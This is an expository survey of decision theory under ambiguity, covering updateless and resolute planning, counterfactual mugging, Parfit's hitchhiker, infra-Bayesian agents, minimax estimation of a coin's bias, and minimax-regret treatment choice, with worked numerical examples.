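Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, apply the resolute approach to the max-min rule. Their agent commits at the start to a complete strategy for a decision tree and never deviates from it. They study how to find the best strategy, which is hard because the agent cannot in general solve the tree one branch at a time.

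A sophisticated agent also does what it planned, so *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, an experimental paper, counts such agents as dynamically consistent. However, a sophisticated agent chooses only from the plans it expects to carry out, which can leave it worse off in every state. Suppose a yellow ball pays 1 in the 90-ball urn, and the agent pays 0.3 to avoid hearing a report of whether the ball is yellow. It then bets on black and gets 0.7 if it wins and −0.3 if it loses. If it had heard the report and still bet on black, it would have had 0.3 more whatever the colour of the ball. A resolute or updateless agent can choose that plan and therefore never pays to avoid the report.

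### The same actions as a Bayesian

An agent with a single prior acts the same way whether it plans ahead or updates, as long as its action after one observation does not affect its payoff after another.

Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws all ten without putting any back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The updateless agent looks for the function from past draws to predictions that has the highest average score over all possible orders.

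The total score for one order is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities that the agent gave to the ten colours as they appeared. These products add up to 1 over all possible sequences of ten colours. Five red and five white balls can appear in 252 equally likely orders, and the average score is highest when each of these orders has a product of 1/252. The agent achieves this by setting the probability of red to the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red and 3/8 after two reds.

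The updateless agent never revises its prior, but its best policy makes the same predictions as a Bayesian who updates after each draw. These predictions score about −7.98 in total, whatever the order of the draws, while always saying 1/2 scores −10.

### Counterfactual mugging

The two procedures can give different answers if an action taken after one observation affects the payoff after another. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known example of this in March 2009, five months before Dai's post.

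In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and predicts reliably. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

Taking utility to be equal to money, the policy of paying is worth

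½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950

before the toss, while the policy of refusing is worth 0. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return, so an agent that has updated on the result refuses. The wiki article on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that this is true of both causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common theories of how an agent should reckon the consequences of its acts. An agent that follows either of them refuses Omega when asked, although it would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The conflict does not require ambiguity, since everyone agrees that the coin is fair. It arises because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

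An updateless agent pays, and Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 10,000a/2 − 50 and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − a)/2, so paying is better when a is above 0.505.

Nesov designed the case to rule out easier reasons for paying. An agent that knew of the deal in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, but this agent learns of it only after the toss. It will never meet Omega again, so it can't be paying to build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, so the agent isn't paying to enrich another version of itself. He grants that paying looks absurd once the coin has landed, and he leaves open whether it counts as winning.

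A commenter on the post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950(1 − r) and refusing is worth $10,000r, so paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. An updateless agent keeps using its original r even after meeting Omega, so whether it pays depends on how likely it once thought it was to meet No-mega instead.

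### The best plan for a set of priors

An agent that combines this procedure with the max-min rule finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility over its set of priors and carries it out. It then keeps to its best plan in both the urn and the two-coin examples, without needing to enlarge its set of priors or discard any.

The agent is dynamically consistent by construction. It ranks its chosen plan at least as high as every other feasible plan, including those that differ from it only after one particular observation, and it keeps using the same ranking. Like the infra-Bayesian agent, it gives up consequentialism. This consistency is little reason to favour the original ranking, because an agent that ranked plans by a foolish rule and never reconsidered would be just as consistent.

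The max-min version can also refuse Omega. If the probability of heads is h, paying has an expected value of 10,100h − 100, which is positive when h is above 1/101. An agent whose priors put h between 0.4 and 0.6 uses the lowest value, 0.4, so it values paying at 3,940 and pays, while an agent that allows for h = 0 values paying at −100 and refuses.

### The 2014 exchange about a mysterious coin

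In 2014, a series of LessWrong posts about Knightian uncertainty prompted an argument over whether an agent that never updates and follows its best plan is still averse to ambiguity. Nate Soares wrote the series after a conversation with a defender of the max-min rule, whom he calls Sir Percy. In one example, Sir Percy knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability p between 0.4 and 0.6. He can bet on heads or on tails, and each bet costs 0.50 and pays 1.10 if it wins.

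The bet on heads is worth 1.1p − 0.5, which is −0.06 at worst, at p = 0.4. The bet on tails is also worth −0.06 at worst, at p = 0.6. Sir Percy refuses either bet alone but accepts both together, because the pair costs 1.00 and is certain to pay 1.10. No single prior leads to these choices, because a Bayesian refuses the bet on heads only if p is at most 5/11 and the bet on tails only if p is at least 6/11.

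One commenter objected that the max-min rule is unstable on reflection. Suppose a separate fair coin decides which of the two bets Sir Percy will be offered, and he must accept or refuse before it lands. Accepting is worth

½(1.1p − 0.5) + ½(1.1(1 − p) − 0.5) = 0.05

for every p, so he accepts. If he sees the fair coin first, he refuses whichever bet it selects. He would therefore rather not see it, or would rather turn himself into an agent that ignores it. Another commenter replied that the trouble lay in the updating and not in the max-min rule, and suggested an updateless agent that uses max-min. The first commenter answered that such an agent would just be a Bayesian. It picks a strategy once, before any observation, and that strategy is one that some Bayesian would also pick. On this view, an agent shows the characteristic aversion to ambiguity only if it updates.

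The reply was a case in which the updateless agent remains cautious. Suppose the agent knows the program that describes its world and can work out which bets it will be offered. In one version, it is only ever offered the bet on heads, and in another, only the bet on tails. In a third, the world splits into two copies, and each copy of the agent is offered a different bet. The agent refuses in the first two versions and accepts in the third.

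The first commenter is right about any single planning problem. If the agent can randomise, its max-min plan is also the best plan for a Bayesian who holds the least favourable prior, so watching them carry out one plan would not distinguish them. But the least favourable prior changes with the problem. A Bayesian with p = 0.4 would refuse the bet on heads but take the bet on tails, which the max-min agent refuses when it is the only one on offer. Aversion to ambiguity does not require updating, because a max-min agent makes Ellsberg's original choices without observing anything.

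The first commenter's point becomes somewhat more convincing again when one plan covers both problems. Raiffa's coin toss combines Ellsberg's two choices in this way. An updateless max-min agent that plans for both results of the toss is indifferent between the usual pair of choices and the opposite pair.

So the agent's caution depends on which offers its plan covers and how likely they are. Suppose the agent is offered the bet on heads with known probability q, and the bet on tails otherwise. The table gives the worst-case value of accepting whichever bet is offered, and of the best plan for an agent that can also randomise.

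| q | Accept whichever bet is offered | Best plan with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | −0.005 | 0.025 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0 |

An agent refuses both bets once q is above 8/11, or about 0.73, if it cannot randomise. If it can, it always takes the rarer bet and takes the more common one just often enough to balance it. When q is 0.75, for example, it accepts every bet on tails and a third of the bets on heads. Its gains and losses then cancel for every p, leaving only the profit built into the odds. It refuses outright only when one of the bets will never be offered.

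This matters because an agent offered the bet on heads could describe the offer in two ways. If it thinks chance could have produced the other offer instead, its plan covers both bets and it accepts. If it thinks it could have worked out the offer before choosing its plan, the plan covers one bet and it refuses. The second commenter assumed that the agent works out as many such facts as it can before it chooses. An agent that was also updateless about those facts would give them probabilities and might accept. The max-min rule doesn't determine where the prior standpoint should be, so two agents with the same uncertainty about the coin can disagree about the bet just because their standpoints differ.

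The hedge also works only if the agent knows q. If the agent thinks that someone who knows p may be choosing which bet to offer, its set of priors should include the case where that person offers the heads bet when p is 0.4. Accepting is then worth −0.06 at worst, so even an agent that plans for both bets together refuses.

### Which objections does planning answer?

Soares ends the series by rejecting the max-min rule, or maximising minimum expected utility (MMEU), in *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* (2014). He argues that an agent following the rule is defensive about one kind of uncertainty but gambles freely on the rest. The agent faces one of two boxes, doesn't know which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

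| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average $5) | Gain $10 |

If utility equals money, drawer A is worth at least 3 and drawer B at least 2. The max-min agent therefore picks A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Planning ahead makes no difference, because the agent chooses once and learns nothing beforehand. The example is a good reason not to substitute max-min for ordinary caution about large losses. That caution belongs in the utility function, as Soares recommends. An agent that minds losing $1,000 enough will choose drawer B under either rule.

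Planning does answer another of Soares's objections. A tennis match is over, and one player was far better than the other, but the agent doesn't know which, so its probability that the first player won could be 0 or 1. Soares says that a max-min agent would turn down odds of a billion to one on the player of its choice, since either player may have been certain to lose. This is true if the agent must name a player outright, but it could instead plan to toss a fair coin and back the first player on heads and the second on tails. With a stake of 1, it would win a billion half the time, whoever won the match. An updateless agent follows this plan and places the bet. An agent that re-evaluates the bet after the coin lands refuses, because the player it would be backing may have been certain to lose.

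### Parfit's hitchhiker and the infra-Bayesian agent

The infra-Bayesian update leads to the same actions as the updateless procedure. To handle predictors, an infra-Bayesian agent needs a hypothesis that specifies what would happen under each policy it might have. Alex Appel calls this the acausal form of a problem and has used it to work through the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker.

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if and only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in the city, the traveller no longer needs the driver. In Appel's version, the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Surviving without paying has a utility of 0.5, surviving and paying has 0.4, and death has 0.

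A traveller who has reached the city and updated in the ordinary way compares 0.5 with 0.4 and keeps his money. The infra-Bayesian traveller restricts each policy's hypothesis to the histories in which he survives and adds the value of the others, which is 0. He doesn't rescale what remains. The policy of paying keeps a weight of 0.99 on survival and the policy of refusing keeps only 0.01, so

paying: 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396,

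refusing: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The traveller pays. Ordinary conditioning would have raised both weights to 1 and left out the fact that a traveller who refuses to pay seldom reaches the city. The example contains no ambiguity, so an updateless agent with a single prior gets the same two numbers.

The acausal form is very general, but it is hard to build a practical learning algorithm on it. Algorithms work better with a causal form, in which the environment responds to the agent's actions one at a time and has no access to its policy. Appel translates the acausal form into the causal one with a device called *Nirvana*. For every policy that a predictor might expect, the agent considers a separate environment with that prediction built in. If the agent acts against the prediction, the environment sends it to Nirvana, an imaginary state with a very high utility N. The agent evaluates each policy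 by its worst environment. An environment with a wrong prediction gives the agent a chance of reaching Nirvana, so if N and that chance are large enough, the worst environment is the one with the correct prediction.

The agent still pays in counterfactual mugging after the translation. Let N be 10,000, which is no more than Omega's prize. A policy of paying is worth 4,950 if Omega expected payment. If Omega expected a refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads and goes to Nirvana on tails, which is worth 5,000. The lower value is 4,950, which is the correct value of paying. A policy of refusing is worth 0 if Omega expected a refusal, so the agent pays.

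The hitchhiker does worse, because a driver who expects a refusal usually leaves him in the desert, where he cannot prove the prediction wrong.

| Policy | Driver expects payment | Driver expects refusal | Lowest value, N = 100 | Lowest value, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01 × N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99 × N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100, the translation preserves the original values. With N = 1, the best utility on the ordinary scale, the traveller still pays, but paying is worth only 0.01 to him. Paying keeps its proper value only if N is at least 39.6. Appel regards the near-tie as a sign that the agent is not reasoning properly, and adds that small changes to such a problem can make the agent choose wrongly.

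Appel's informal test for a safe translation is whether an agent the predictor has misjudged would have a good chance of reaching the situation where it can prove the prediction wrong. In counterfactual mugging, that chance is one half. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone, the chance is 1 because the agent always gets to choose. With an infinite N, any positive chance is enough, though Appel prefers N = 1 for other reasons. If the driver never makes a mistake, even an infinite N does not help, because a traveller whom the driver expects to refuse dies whatever his policy is. Paying and refusing then both have a worst case of 0, whereas in the acausal form the traveller values paying at 0.4 and refusing at 0.

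## Does a max-min planner learn from data?

An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence if its plan makes its actions depend on what it observes, as Dai's example with ten balls showed. A max-min agent has a reason to choose such a plan if using the data can improve its worst case. This is possible when the agent has to estimate an unknown quantity, but not in every problem. Even when the best plan uses the data, it can prescribe an action that few people would take after seeing the same data.

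### Estimating a coin's bias

A coin lands heads with probability θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent will see n tosses and then estimate θ. Its loss is the squared difference between the estimate and θ. A plan assigns an estimate to each possible number of heads, X. A plan's *risk* at θ is its expected loss if θ is the true bias, and Wald's minimax criterion selects the plan with the lowest maximum risk. This is the max-min rule with utility equal to minus the loss and a set of priors that contains every distribution over θ.

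If the agent estimates θ by the proportion of heads, X/n, its risk is θ(1 − θ)/n, which is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n). The agent can lower this maximum by pulling its estimates towards 1/2, as if it had seen k extra heads and k extra tails. The estimate is then (X + k)/(n + 2k), and its risk is

[k² + (n − 4k²) · θ(1 − θ)] / (n + 2k)².

When k = √n/2, the term containing θ disappears. The estimate becomes

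(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

and its risk is 1/(4(√n + 1)²) whatever the bias.

No other plan has a lower maximum risk. A Bayesian would use the same estimate with a beta prior whose parameters both equal √n/2, because that prior affects the estimate in the same way as √n/2 extra heads and √n/2 extra tails. Under this prior, no other plan has a lower average risk. A plan's maximum risk cannot be below its average, so no plan can improve on the constant risk, and the beta prior is least favourable. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) applies the same argument to genetics, where each person's two copies of a gene take the place of two tosses.

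For 100 tosses, the prior is Beta(5, 5) and the estimate is (X + 5)/110.

| Plan | Estimate after 70 heads in 100 | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Proportion of heads | 0.7 | 0.0025 |
| Minimax | 0.682 | 0.00207 |

The minimax planner therefore uses the data almost as fully as someone who reports the proportion of heads, even though it never revises its set of priors. It benefits from learning because ignoring the tosses would make its maximum risk about 121 times as high.

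With a single toss, a plan consists of just two numbers, the estimate after tails and the estimate after heads. *An elementary approach for minimax estimation of Bernoulli proportion* (2020) writes out the risk for any such pair. If the agent says 1/4 after tails and 3/4 after heads, the risk is

(θ − 1/4)² · (1 − θ) + (θ − 3/4)² · θ = 1/16

for every θ. Reporting the proportion of heads means saying 0 or 1, and its risk reaches 1/4, no better than ignoring the toss.

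The minimax plan has a lower maximum risk than the proportion of heads, but a higher risk when the coin is far from fair. With 100 tosses, the proportion of heads has the lower risk if θ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. At θ = 0.1, its risk is 0.0009, less than half that of the minimax plan. With 10,000 tosses, the minimax plan has the lower risk only if θ is between about 0.43 and 0.57.

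### A prior that depends on the experiment

The least favourable prior depends on how many tosses the agent expects to see. For 10,000 tosses it is Beta(50, 50), which is concentrated much more tightly around 1/2 than Beta(5, 5). Deciding to toss a coin more often gives no reason to be more confident that it is fair, so the prior does not represent what the planner believes about the coin.

The difference matters if something interrupts the experiment. Suppose two agents have each seen 70 heads in 100 tosses when the coin is lost. One had planned for 100 tosses and estimates 0.682. The other had planned for 10,000, so its plan contains no estimate for this case. If it treats its least favourable prior as its belief and updates it, it estimates (70 + 50)/(100 + 100) = 0.6. An updateless agent's estimate would depend on how it describes the interruptions that could have happened.

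The prior also depends on the loss. *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) considers an agent that sees one toss and must then state a probability for the next, with relative entropy as the loss. The minimax agent assigns heads probability 1/5 after tails and 4/5 after heads, whereas under squared error it assigns 1/4 and 3/4. A Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior gives the relative-entropy answers, but so does every other prior under which θ averages 1/2 and θ² averages 2/5, so the agent's plan doesn't determine a unique prior.

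A different loss can also remove the reason for pulling estimates towards 1/2. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors matter more for very biased coins. The proportion of heads then has a constant risk of 1/n. The mean of an updated beta prior with fixed positive parameters, such as the estimate that was minimax under plain squared error, has an unbounded risk as θ approaches 0 or 1.

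Statisticians can use the least favourable prior to compute minimax estimators without believing that prior. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) finds such estimators by searching for the prior with convex optimisation. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) reports that solving for the prior is more efficient than solving for the estimator directly.

### When the worst case leaves nothing to learn

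Suppose that after a trial, a doctor must choose between treatments A and B for future patients. Utility is the share of those patients who recover, and each treatment's recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case neither treatment ever works, so every plan has a minimum value of 0. The max-min rule therefore ranks a plan that follows the evidence no higher than one that ignores it.

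The coin planner avoided this problem because its loss already compared its result with that of someone who knew θ, whose loss would be 0. In the treatment problem, the agent can make the same comparison by minimising its maximum *regret*, which is how much worse it does than it could have done had it known the true recovery rates. If both treatments are useless, no plan has any regret. Regret is possible only when one treatment is better than the other, and then the trial helps the agent find out which.

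Minimising maximum regret is a max-min problem with negative regret in place of utility, so the best plan is again optimal under a least favourable prior. But the ranking of two plans can depend on which other plans are available, because adding a plan can raise the best achievable utility in some states more than in others.

### Plans that a researcher would abandon

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, ask whether researchers would still want to follow such plans after seeing the data. They use the usual proof for a single prior to show that, if a least favourable prior exists, the planned action is optimal under its Bayesian update after almost every observation the prior allows.

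A researcher can therefore check a plan after the data arrive by working out the assumptions in the updated least favourable prior and asking whether they are credible.

Lim and Park apply the check to an example from the economist Jörg Stoye. A fair coin decides which of two treatments each of 1,100 patients receives. By chance, 1,000 receive treatment A and 550 of them recover, while 100 receive treatment B and 99 of them recover. The minimax-regret plan gives future patients treatment A.

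The plan chooses the treatment with more points. B gets one point for each recovery on B and each failure on A, for a total of 99 + 450 = 549. A gets one point for each recovery on A and each failure on B, for a total of 550 + 1 = 551. The plan therefore chooses A by two points, even though the recovery rate is 55% on A and 99% on B.

Under one least favourable prior, the better treatment cures about 51% of patients and the other about 49%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A recovery on B and a failure on A are then equally good evidence for B, so counting points is the right way to use the data. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem puts all its probability on a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. To defend treatment A, the researcher would have to attribute nearly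 all of that difference to luck.

A fair coin almost never splits 1,100 patients this unevenly, so what the plan prescribes for that split hardly affects its expected regret. The case is therefore weak evidence against the plan as a whole. But for the same reason, the researcher could switch to B after this one result and raise the worst-case regret by only a negligible amount.

The problem also occurs in ordinary data. Lim and Park reanalyse an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom underestimated how many other men supported women working outside the home. The experimenters corrected this belief for half of them. With the correction, 32% then signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23.5% without it.

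In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the correction signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041 in favour of the correction. The minimax-regret plan withholds it, because the points are 22 for and 24 against. Lim and Park find 18 subgroups in which the plan withholds the correction despite a statistically significant benefit, 2 at the 5% level and 16 only at the 10% level. These cases show that modest imbalances between the two arms are enough to produce recommendations that are hard to defend. They do not establish that the correction works for those particular men, because the subgroups overlap and come from a search over many combinations of characteristics. In some other subgroups, the plan provides the correction even though the estimated effect is negative.

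In another example, the plan ignores some of the evidence altogether. A government is considering a policy and has two studies from other populations. The effect in its own population may differ by up to 2 from the effect in the first study population and by up to 1 from the effect in the second. Each result has a standard error of 1. Under the minimax-regret plan, the government uses only the second study and adopts the policy if that study's result is zero or positive.

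Suppose the results are 5 and −0.05. The government rejects the policy, although the first study suggests a large benefit even after allowing for the possible difference between populations, with a conservative lower bound of 5 − 1.96 − 2 = 1.04. Under every least favourable prior, the effect at home is about 1.13 or −1.13, and the effect in the first study population is at most about 3.13. One such prior sets the effect in that population to zero whether the policy helps or harms at home, so the first study provides no evidence about which is true. That assumption was a useful precaution when choosing a plan, but it is very hard to believe after a result of 5.

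### Planning with the later judgement in mind

Lim and Park propose criteria that make the agent's plan agree with its later choice. The agent starts with one distribution μ over the possible observations. For each observation o, it also specifies a set C(o) of distributions that it would use after seeing o. It values a plan π at

V(π) = Σₒ μ(o) · min over Q in C(o) of E_Q[u(π(o))].

A second version replaces minimum expected utility with maximum expected regret. In both versions, each observation contributes a separate term, so the agent can choose its best action after observation o without considering other observations. If the agent can choose any plan, the weights in μ do not affect its choices.

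For the utility version, Lim and Park show that the formula holds exactly when the agent meets three conditions. First, it maximises expected utility when outcomes depend only on the data. Second, its comparison of two actions after one observation does not depend on what it would do after a different observation, which is the sure-thing principle restricted to data. Third, it follows the max-min rule after each observation.

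The sets C(o) can be chosen without updating any priors. For example, they can contain every distribution over a confidence interval, which gives the "as-if" approach of the economist Charles Manski. If the interval is symmetric around the estimated effect, the agent minimises its regret by choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate. It chooses treatment B in Stoye's example and provides the correction in the Saudi subgroup. With the two studies, it uses a confidence set from about 1.05 to 2.90 and so adopts the policy.

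These recommendations are better because of how the agent chooses the sets C(o), which entirely determines how well it learns. Consistency doesn't explain the improvement, since an agent that used the same set after every observation would also satisfy Lim and Park's conditions and would learn nothing.

The agent also gives up the guarantee that minimax regret provided beforehand. Lim and Park note that choosing the treatment with the higher success rate approximately achieves that guarantee in large samples, so the agent may lose little in treatment trials. A more basic limit is that the agent must have a single distribution over what it will observe. In Ellsberg's urn, it would need to settle on a probability for the report "yellow", which it cannot do.

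### How much prior-by-prior updating can learn

The coin planner's set contains every distribution over θ. If an agent with this set updates each prior separately, it learns nothing from any number of tosses. Suppose that θ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and takes one of finitely many values. For any distribution Q over these values, dividing each probability in Q by the likelihood of the data at that value and rescaling gives a prior that updates to Q. The updated set therefore still contains every distribution, as Lim and Park observe.

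After 70 heads in 100 tosses, an agent that updates prior by prior has no more reason than before to rule out a bias near 0 or near 1, so under the max-min rule it estimates 1/2. Before the tosses, it would have planned to estimate 0.682 for this result. Updating prior by prior therefore raises its maximum risk from about 0.002 to 0.25.

The agent can learn if its set leaves out priors that are too stubborn. In the 1990s, the statistician Peter Walley proposed an *imprecise beta model*, in which every prior carries the same weight as a fixed number s of earlier tosses, but the proportion t of heads among them can be anything between 0 and 1. After X heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

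(X + s·t) / (n + s).

With s = 2, the agent's probability for heads on the next toss ranges from 0 to 1 before any tosses, from 7/12 to 9/12 after 7 heads in 10, and from about 0.686 to 0.706 after 70 heads in 100. The agent can therefore start with no opinion about the next toss and still learn quickly. The width of the range after n tosses is s/(n + s), so an agent with a larger s needs more data to become less cautious.

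Learning in this way does not make the agent consistent. Suppose it will see one toss and then bet on the next, with a payoff of 1 if it wins. A plan to bet on the same side again wins with probability

1 − (4/3) · t · (1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 1/2, where it equals 2/3. This is the best the agent can guarantee. After seeing heads, however, its probability of another head runs from 1/3 to 1. The max-min rule now favours a fair coin toss between the two bets, which wins half the time, over a bet on heads, whose worst case is 1/3. The agent has learned that heads is more likely than it might have been, but it still abandons a plan that would have used this information better.

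In this case, the conflict disappears with more data. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, even the lowest probability of heads is above 1/2, so the updated agent bets on heads, as an ordinary Bayesian would.

### Learning with a likelihood threshold

In 2007, Epstein and Schneider instead separated what the agent can learn from what it cannot. A parameter θ describes the features that stay the same from one observation to the next, and the agent has a set of priors over θ. The agent also has a set of likelihoods, each giving the probability of an observation for every θ. A different likelihood may apply each time, so the agent cannot learn which one will apply next, however much data it sees.

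A *theory* consists of one prior and one likelihood for each past observation. After every observation the agent goes through these steps:

1. It calculates the probability that each theory gave to everything observed so far.
2. It keeps the theories whose probability is at least a fixed fraction α of the highest.
3. It applies Bayes' rule within each theory it keeps, which gives a set of distributions over θ.
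4. It combines each of these distributions with every likelihood to get a set of probabilities for the next observation.

The threshold lets the agent learn even when updating cannot change any individual prior. Suppose each prior assigns probability 1 to one bias for the coin, and the set includes every bias between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule leaves each of these priors unchanged, so prior-by-prior updating keeps the whole range. With α = 1/10, an agent that has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses keeps only the biases from about 0.60 to 0.79. After 700 heads in 1,000, it keeps those from about 0.67 to 0.73. These ranges are likelihood-ratio confidence intervals.

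Some ambiguity can remain however long the agent observes. For example, an agent might draw one ball each day from a new urn of ten. Nine of the balls have the same colours every day, and someone chooses the tenth ball's colour each day by an unknown method. If 55% of the balls drawn over many years are black, the agent can conclude that five of the nine are black. Four would allow at most 50% black draws on average, and six would require at least 60%. But tomorrow's chance of drawing black could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, because the tenth ball may be either colour.

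Epstein and Schneider's agent plans by working backwards through its sets of probabilities for the next observation. These sets together form a rectangular set, so the agent is dynamically consistent. As under Kovach's rule, a high threshold for keeping a theory makes the agent learn quickly but discard theories on little evidence, while a low threshold keeps it cautious for longer.

### Giving up experiments too soon

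In the cases so far, the agent receives data whatever it does. An agent that must act to learn faces a further problem, because the actions it could learn from are the ones whose odds it does not know. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with the smooth ambiguity model, which approaches max-min as aversion to ambiguity increases.

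One of their examples uses a three-colour urn like Ellsberg's. In the colours used here, a third of the balls are red, and the share of yellow balls is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. In each period the agent bets on red or yellow and learns only whether it won. A bet on red wins a third of the time under every composition, so the agent can learn about the composition only by betting on yellow.

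The agent can bet on red forever, or it can try yellow once, then stay with yellow if it wins and return to red if it loses. An ambiguity-neutral agent always prefers to try yellow, because the first bet is worth 1/3 to it either way and what it learns raises the average value of each later bet to about 0.41. An ambiguity-averse agent values the first bet on yellow at less than 1/3. It still experiments if its aversion is mild and it cares enough about the future, but if its aversion is strong enough, it bets on red forever, even if two thirds of the balls are yellow. Battigalli and colleagues call this a "certainty trap".

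A max-min agent stays in the trap even if it commits to a plan. The table shows each strategy's expected discounted winnings when the agent values each period's winnings 0.9 times as much as the previous period's.

| Strategy | No yellow | 1/3 yellow | 2/3 yellow | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Try yellow first | 3.00 | 3.33 | 5.67 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

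A max-min planner chooses red, because trying yellow would cost it 0.33 if there are no yellow balls. The experiment cannot improve that worst case, however patient the agent is. A planner that minimises its largest regret tries yellow, because it could otherwise miss out on 3.33 in winnings. So an updateless agent may follow its plan perfectly and still never learn what it needs to know.

In other cases, an agent fails to learn because it can't keep to a plan. Battigalli and colleagues describe a strongly ambiguity-averse agent that can pay a small fee to see the ball drawn after a bet on red. The share of yellow balls is either 1/4 or 5/12. The agent's best plan is to pay, then bet on yellow if the ball was yellow and on red otherwise. Before the draw, it values the next bet under this plan at 0.336, slightly more than the 1/3 it would get from betting on red regardless. But once it has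 seen a yellow ball, it values a bet on yellow at only 0.321 and goes back to red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and does not pay. A resolute agent with the same preferences would pay and use the information. A max-min planner would still decline, because the plan wins with probability only 0.3125 if a quarter of the balls are yellow.

Battigalli and colleagues prove that if an ambiguity-neutral agent would choose an action with known odds, a strictly ambiguity-averse agent with the same beliefs would also choose one. When only one action has unknown odds, the averse agent settles on its final behaviour at least as quickly as the neutral agent and is no more likely to end up with the actually best action. They use the smooth model, but they cite Jian Li, who reaches consistent conclusions with a max-min rule applied one period at a time.

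An agent that dislikes ambiguity does little to remove it because the agent often cannot get the information without taking the ambiguous bet. In experiments by Christopher Anderson, people were willing to pay to learn the odds but experimented less than a Bayesian with the same willingness to pay would have, which fits this explanation.

### Rebuilding the set as data arrive

In practice, an organisation may re-estimate its best guess whenever new data arrive and then draw a new set of distributions around it. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, shows that this can also cause a reversal, even if the organisation calculates every probability correctly.

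Suppose an agent's best estimate of the probability of a hypothesis H is 1/2, and its set of priors ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A signal that is right 80% of the time then indicates that H is true, which raises the best estimate to 0.8. Prior-by-prior updating would give a range from about 0.632 to 0.903, but the agent instead sets a new range of 0.7 to 0.9.

The agent can now take a safe payoff of 0.3 or a gamble that pays 1 if H is true and −1 if it is false. The gamble's lowest expected value is 2 × 0.632 − 1 = 0.263 under the updated set and 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 under the new one. Before the signal, the agent planned to take the safe payoff, but afterwards it takes the gamble, which is worth about 0.037 less under its original priors. Yanç calls the loss from such changes, measured by the earlier set, the price of relearning.

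Making each set rectangular does not solve this problem, because the agent has replaced one set with another.

Rebuilding the set of priors is harmless if the agent keeps the set's width constant in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the result is then the same as prior-by-prior updating. Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prior, in this case ln 4, so it shifts the range without changing its width. The original range and its updated version are both about 1.69 wide in log-odds, while the new range from 0.7 to 0.9 is only about 1.35 wide. If the agent narrows the width as its sample grows, as statisticians often do, it changes the standard by which it judged its earlier plans.

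Yanç extends this idea to any finite number of hypotheses and proves that three properties cannot coexist. The agent has lasting ambiguity, its rebuilt sets always match the prior-by-prior updates of its earlier ones, and the whole set shrinks to a single distribution that gives every hypothesis positive probability. The proof assumes that:

- the rebuilt set depends only on the date and the current best estimate, and changes continuously with that estimate;
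- each set is closed and bounded in log-odds;
- the agent can receive arbitrarily weak evidence;
- combinations of the possible pieces of evidence, added or subtracted in log-odds, can come as close as desired to any change in the best estimate.

Almost uninformative evidence should leave the agent's set of beliefs almost unchanged, so the shape of the set cannot depend on the date. Other evidence moves the best estimate without changing the shape, so the shape must also be the same for every estimate. So if the set shrinks to a point at any date or estimate, it must have been a point at all of them, and the agent never had any ambiguity.

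The assumptions exclude some common cases. A signal that is always 80% reliable can change the log-odds only in steps of ln 4, so the theorem does not cover Yanç's example, although the reversal in it is real. The theorem also does not prevent an agent from becoming confident that one hypothesis is true. Three agreeing signals move the range from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.965–0.993 without any rebuilding, because a fixed width in log-odds corresponds to a smaller range of probabilities closer to 1.

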